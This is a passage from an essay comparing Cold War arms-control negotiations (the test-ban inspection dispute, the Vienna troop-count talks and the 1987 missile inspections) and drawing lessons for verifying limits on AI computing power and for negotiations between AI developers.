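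Dean then explained what "small" meant. The Americans had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 of these tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections, and American scientists thought there might be as many as 100, which gave 20. Dean said that better instruments had since allowed fewer inspections, but that the number would be nearer eight or ten than two or three. Kuznetsov said that in that case there could be no agreement.

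Dean had instructions not to discuss numbers until the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle, so he had a strong reason to write this letter whether or not it was accurate. Kennedy's letter doesn't confirm his account, since Kennedy was relying on what Dean had told him. But a State Department colleague attended the November meeting, and Dean says he reported it to Washington afterwards, so a false account would have been risky. The Soviet account is also less consistent, since Dean offers two to four inspections in one version and exactly three in another.

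Even on Dean's own account, Kuznetsov could easily have come away with a hint to report. "Small" and "reasonable" are vague, and a Soviet official who knew that his leader wanted a deal at two or three might have heard what he hoped to hear. He may also have been encouraged by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had apparently given a Soviet scientist the impression that an offer of three or four would lead to a compromise at about five.

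#### Whether Khrushchev believed it

Khrushchev may have thought the Americans would accept three inspections, and his annoyance when they refused seems to have been real. In April 1963 he told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to agree to three on the understanding that this would produce a treaty, and that the American refusal had made him look foolish.

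The complaint was also useful to Khrushchev. If the Americans had asked for three inspections, he could present that number as a final offer rather than an opening one. His mention of the Council of Ministers suggested that he couldn't go any higher, as a reference to the Senate would for an American negotiator. The Soviet Union had already offered three inspections a year in 1960, before it withdrew its agreement to any inspections in November 1961. So Khrushchev may have chosen his number first and later found support for it in Dean's remarks. The surviving evidence fits a sincere misunderstanding somewhat better, because a leader who had invented the hint would have expected Kennedy to deny it at once.

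The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, discussed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections with the American diplomat Averell Harriman on 28 December, according to the US State Department's *December 1962*, a catalogue of documents. So within days of Khrushchev's letter, the two governments had a private channel for clearing up the confusion. They still disagreed about the number of inspections two months later, which suggests that confusion was only part of the problem.

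#### What the numbers were worth

In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union stayed at three. To see what the difference meant, suppose there were 60 unidentified tremors a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
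|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 17% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by going to the most suspicious places first. Still, seven inspections would have been about twice as likely as three to catch a cheat, and neither was likely to expose a lone secret test. Someone who thought only a long series of secret tests would matter could reasonably have accepted three inspections.

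Dean also objected to Kuznetsov that two or three inspections a year would really give the Americans only one, because they could never risk using the last, and each use would start an argument about whether they were entitled to the rest.

A deal may not have been possible. Wiesner seems to have thought that five inspections might be enough, but Kennedy never offered that number, and he needed two-thirds of the Senate. Khrushchev never went above three. If those were their real limits, speaking more plainly in New York would have prevented some bad feeling but would not have produced a treaty. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work, including who could demand one.

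In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and proposed a narrower ban. The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground. The governments therefore didn't have to settle how many inspections either side could really accept. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades, so the treaty limited their weapons programmes much less than a full ban would have.

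### The troop talks in Vienna, 1973–89

In the test-ban talks, the dispute was over what a government would accept. The talks on reducing troops in Central Europe stalled over a seemingly much simpler question, how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there. These talks began in Vienna in October 1973 and ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

NATO wanted each alliance to reduce its ground troops in the region to 700,000. It counted about 791,000 of its own and estimated that the Warsaw Pact had about 962,000. In June 1976 the Pact reported about 805,000. The table shows why the difference mattered.

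| | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 791,000 | 91,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's count | 962,000 | 262,000 |

The Pact's figures showed that the alliances were nearly equal and implied nearly equal cuts, while NATO's figures implied that the Pact had to cut almost three times as many troops as NATO. Each estimate supported the terms its alliance wanted, so an outsider would have been right to suspect both estimates.

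Western governments struggled to establish the true figure. According to a CIA history of the agency's work on the Warsaw Pact, analysts had mostly estimated the size of Soviet units by extrapolation, and the Vienna talks created a demand for actual counts. Satellite photographs showed tanks well but were poor evidence of how many men belonged to a unit. The breakthrough came from secret sources, most importantly Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff. But such evidence is almost useless for settling an argument with the other side, because NATO could not show the Soviet delegation its best reasons for doubting the Soviet figures without endangering its sources.

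#### The figures of 1988 and 1989

In November 1988 NATO published a new count of the forces in Europe and challenged the Warsaw Pact to do the same, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact published its own figures on 30 January 1989, in the last week of the Vienna talks. Both counts covered all of Europe, so they can't be compared with the 1976 figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed the two counts side by side. The Pact's personnel figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

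| | Pact forces: NATO's count | Pact forces: Pact's count | NATO forces: NATO's count | NATO forces: Pact's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 71,560 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 7,876 | 3,977 | 7,130 |
| Personnel | 3.1 million | 3.6 million | 2.2 million | 3.7 million |

The Warsaw Pact admitted to having more tanks and more artillery than NATO had said it had. Most of the remaining disagreement was about NATO's forces. NATO put the Pact's advantage in tanks at three to one, while the Pact put it at less than two to one.

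Much of this came from different rules for counting. The Pact included naval and air force personnel, which NATO left out. It also counted smaller guns and mortars as artillery, and the two sides treated equipment in storage differently. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* objected that the Pact had included American forces with missions outside Europe, but he welcomed the publication because the Pact had previously kept such figures secret.

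None of these rules is obviously dishonest, but each alliance chose its own. The Pact's rules made the two alliances look equal, while NATO's made the Pact look overwhelmingly stronger.

#### Why the Pact decided to be accurate

At a meeting of Warsaw Pact defence ministers in July 1988, the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov, said that the figures they published on their forces had to be exact. He said the West already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, so it would notice if the figures were too low, and inspectors would find out if they were too high. His remarks are recorded in *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), a document from an East German military archive that RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, has put online in translation.

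Yazov expected a false figure to fail, and he gave no sign of thinking that honesty was good in itself. His expectation gives an outsider a strong reason to believe the result, since the ministers didn't know that anyone in the West would read what he said. His reasoning also resembles the logic of the random audits described earlier.

He seems to have overestimated what NATO knew. NATO's published count of Pact tanks was about 8,000 lower than the Pact's own, although the counting rules may explain some of that gap. A party may therefore be honest because it thinks others can check its claims, even if they can't check them very well. The effect would have been weaker if NATO had published its estimate before the Pact decided on its own figures.

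Participants at the meeting had aims besides candour. Yazov wanted agreement on the figures before deciding "what to put into storage", and a Soviet general stressed that the Pact would publish totals without a breakdown by country or region. Totals alone are much harder to check. The Polish minister asked for propaganda to accompany the figures, so that the West couldn't use them to justify a new arms race.

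The Pact's officials may also have believed more of their own argument than Western governments supposed. According to the National Security Archive, which has published many of the alliance's internal documents, they saw the military balance as much more favourable to the West than the West did. Yazov told the ministers in private that the two alliances were roughly equal. He accepted that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks but thought NATO's better tanks, aircraft and helicopters made up for them. So at least some of the Soviet diplomats who said the alliances were equal were probably sincere.

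#### Agreeing without an agreed count

The missing figure did less harm to the Vienna talks than their length suggests, because neither side badly needed a result. Western European governments had wanted negotiations largely to give the US Congress a reason to keep American troops in Europe while the talks lasted, and talks without progress served that purpose nearly as well as a treaty.

The two sides could also have avoided the dispute by agreeing on a ceiling instead of the size of each side's cut. A baseline matters most when a treaty sets the size of the cut. If the Pact really had 962,000 soldiers and NATO had accepted the 805,000 it declared, a cut of 105,000 would have left the Pact with 857,000. With a ceiling, the two sides don't have to agree on where they started, as long as inspectors can count what is left. In December 1985 NATO made a similar offer to stop insisting on agreed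 figures before the first reductions in return for 30 inspections a year, but the Pact refused the inspections.

The successor talks opened on 9 March 1989 and produced a treaty in 20 months. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reported that American officials had called the Pact's figures "in the right ballpark". The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals and gave both sides the right to inspect. Gorbachev already wanted to reduce his forces, which probably mattered more than the published figures. Before he signed the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

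A limit on AI computing power would raise the same two questions. Developers would have to agree on whether to count chips in storage, rented chips and chips used only to serve customers, and each would prefer rules that made its own total look small. A ceiling that inspectors can check would be easier to agree on than a percentage cut from totals the developers declare themselves.

### The missile inspections of 1987

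For most of the Cold War, American officials could demand strict inspections without worrying much about how they would affect Americans, because the Soviet Union was almost sure to refuse. This changed in September 1986, when Soviet negotiators in Stockholm accepted inspections of military exercises. The following spring, during negotiations to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed that each side be allowed to inspect, at short notice, places where it suspected the other of hiding missiles. Newspapers summed up the American position as "anywhere, anytime".

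By that summer the Soviets had said they would accept very intrusive inspections. They wanted the same rights in return, at American bases in Western Europe and factories in the United States. In August the Reagan administration dropped the most far-reaching of its demands.

The final terms, in the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, were much narrower. For 13 years, each country could inspect sites that the other had listed, including some that no longer held missiles, but it could not demand to see any others. Each was allowed 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and later 10. Each could also keep inspectors permanently outside one factory on the other's territory.

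The administration had a reasonable explanation for its retreat, but it didn't explain why inspectors no longer needed to look for hidden missiles. In July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate all the missiles in question, when earlier drafts would have let each side keep 100 warheads. A total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because a single missile in the field proves a violation. But hidden missiles would matter more, if anything, once the rest were gone.

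The other reason was that Americans had begun to think seriously about having Soviet inspectors at home. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors had secrets to protect, private companies had constitutional rights against searches, and the European countries where American missiles stood would have to agree. Most of the administration had probably never worked out what the United States would give up by accepting the inspections, because it had never needed to, though a few officials may have asked for so much only because they expected Moscow to refuse, as critics said. An unverified statement about what a party would accept can be wrong even if the speaker isn't lying.

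The chemical weapons talks followed much the same course. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections that a country would have no right to refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in August 1987, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker inspections.

#### Inspecting without learning too much

Inspectors had to be able to recognise a banned missile without learning much about the permitted ones. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and now made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty did not cover. Their first stages looked alike from outside. American inspectors at the gate could measure the vehicles that left and, after some argument, were allowed to X-ray part of a missile inside its container. At the old SS-20 bases, which now held SS-25s, they used neutron detectors, which could distinguish the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's one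 without revealing how a warhead was built.

These methods worked because inspectors had to answer only one narrow question about a large object in each inspection. Inspectors of a data centre would need an equally narrow question, such as whether a group of chips is exchanging as much data as a large training run requires. The verification methods described earlier are partly attempts to find such questions.

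By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. But in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned Soviet type, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union had transferred them before signing the treaty and had not mentioned them. Inspectors did not find them because they could visit only the sites listed under the treaty, and the missiles were kept elsewhere.

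### Comparing the four cases

| Negotiation | What one side needed to know | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | The lowest ratio Japan would accept | Japan's secret instructions |
| Test ban, 1962–63 | The fewest inspections the United States would accept | Remarks in private conversations |
| Vienna, 1973–89 | How many troops the Warsaw Pact had | The Pact's totals, satellites and spies |
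| Missiles, 1987 | How much inspection the United States really wanted | Its response when Moscow said yes |

Intercepted instructions were the best evidence of a reservation price, but AI negotiators can't count on having anything similar. The nearest lawful equivalent is a candid board paper of the kind described earlier. The Japanese telegrams suggest that an auditor should look for conditions in such a paper as well as figures, because a board that would never agree to an unconditional six-month pause might accept one that came with a guarantee about its rivals.

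Informal hints were the worst evidence. The exchange between Dean and Kuznetsov would have been harmless if one of them had written down a number and the other had confirmed it. Private talks can be more honest than public ones, as an earlier section explains, but a speaker who can later deny a remark risks little by making it, and a listener who wants an agreement may take it for an offer. Executives who discuss a slowdown in private should therefore expect their companies' accounts of the conversation to differ.

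Accepting a demand is an easy way to find out whether the other side meant it, and the AI negotiations offer several opportunities to do this. If China offered a verified joint pause, Amodei's answer would reveal more than further essays about the least favorable terms Anthropic would accept. Washington could also test Gao Wen's position by proposing a ban on systems that rewrite their own goals. But the acceptance has to be credible, because an offer that the other side dismisses as propaganda won't show whether it meant the demand. In 1987, the United States retreated from its own demand only once Soviet agreement looked real.

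A party can also have innocent reasons for narrowing what it agreed to. OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as an employee, then announced narrower terms. Like the Reagan administration, it may have found out what it had offered only when it had to draft the details.

Nobody in the four cases established what the other side would really lose by accepting limits. The negotiators in Washington knew what Japan would accept, which was enough to reach a deal. The test-ban negotiators changed the terms so that the disputed number no longer mattered, and the missile negotiators relied on inspections instead of trust. In Vienna, one side insisted for twelve years on agreeing about the facts first, and the talks ended without a treaty.

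#### How far the comparison goes

These cases are famous partly because they are well documented, and that makes them unrepresentative. The story of the Japanese telegrams is well known because Yardley wrote a book to earn money. Negotiations in which a party hid its true limit leave little evidence, since the other side never learned that it had missed anything. Rivals who never began to negotiate leave even less, and Coe and Vaynman's work on the rarity of arms control suggests that there are many of them. American records are also easier to consult than Soviet ones, so more is known about what Dean told Washington than about what Kuznetsov told Moscow.

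Three of the four negotiations also ended in a treaty of some kind, which is probably a better record than arms control has in general. Four cases chosen in this way can show how a method works or fails, but not how often it does either.

Battleships were also easier to negotiate over than AI. They took years to build and were impossible to hide, so a ratio agreed in 1922 was still meaningful in 1930, and American and Japanese admirals had roughly the same understanding of what 52,500 tons represented. Even so, the treaty didn't limit cruisers, and Britain and Japan built more of them than the United States did. As a result, the United States fell behind Britain, and the real ratio shifted from 5:5:3 almost to 5:4:3.

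A lead in AI has no agreed unit. Developers measure it in months, but the number is partly guesswork, and a developer that is three months ahead in writing software may have no lead in biology. A lead can also disappear during the negotiations. The Vienna talks failed to agree on a number of soldiers in fifteen years, even though soldiers are a clearer unit than a lead in AI. Chips are similar enough to soldiers and tanks that this history is useful to people designing limits on computing power. It is much less useful for deciding whether a developer is right that a pause would end its lead.
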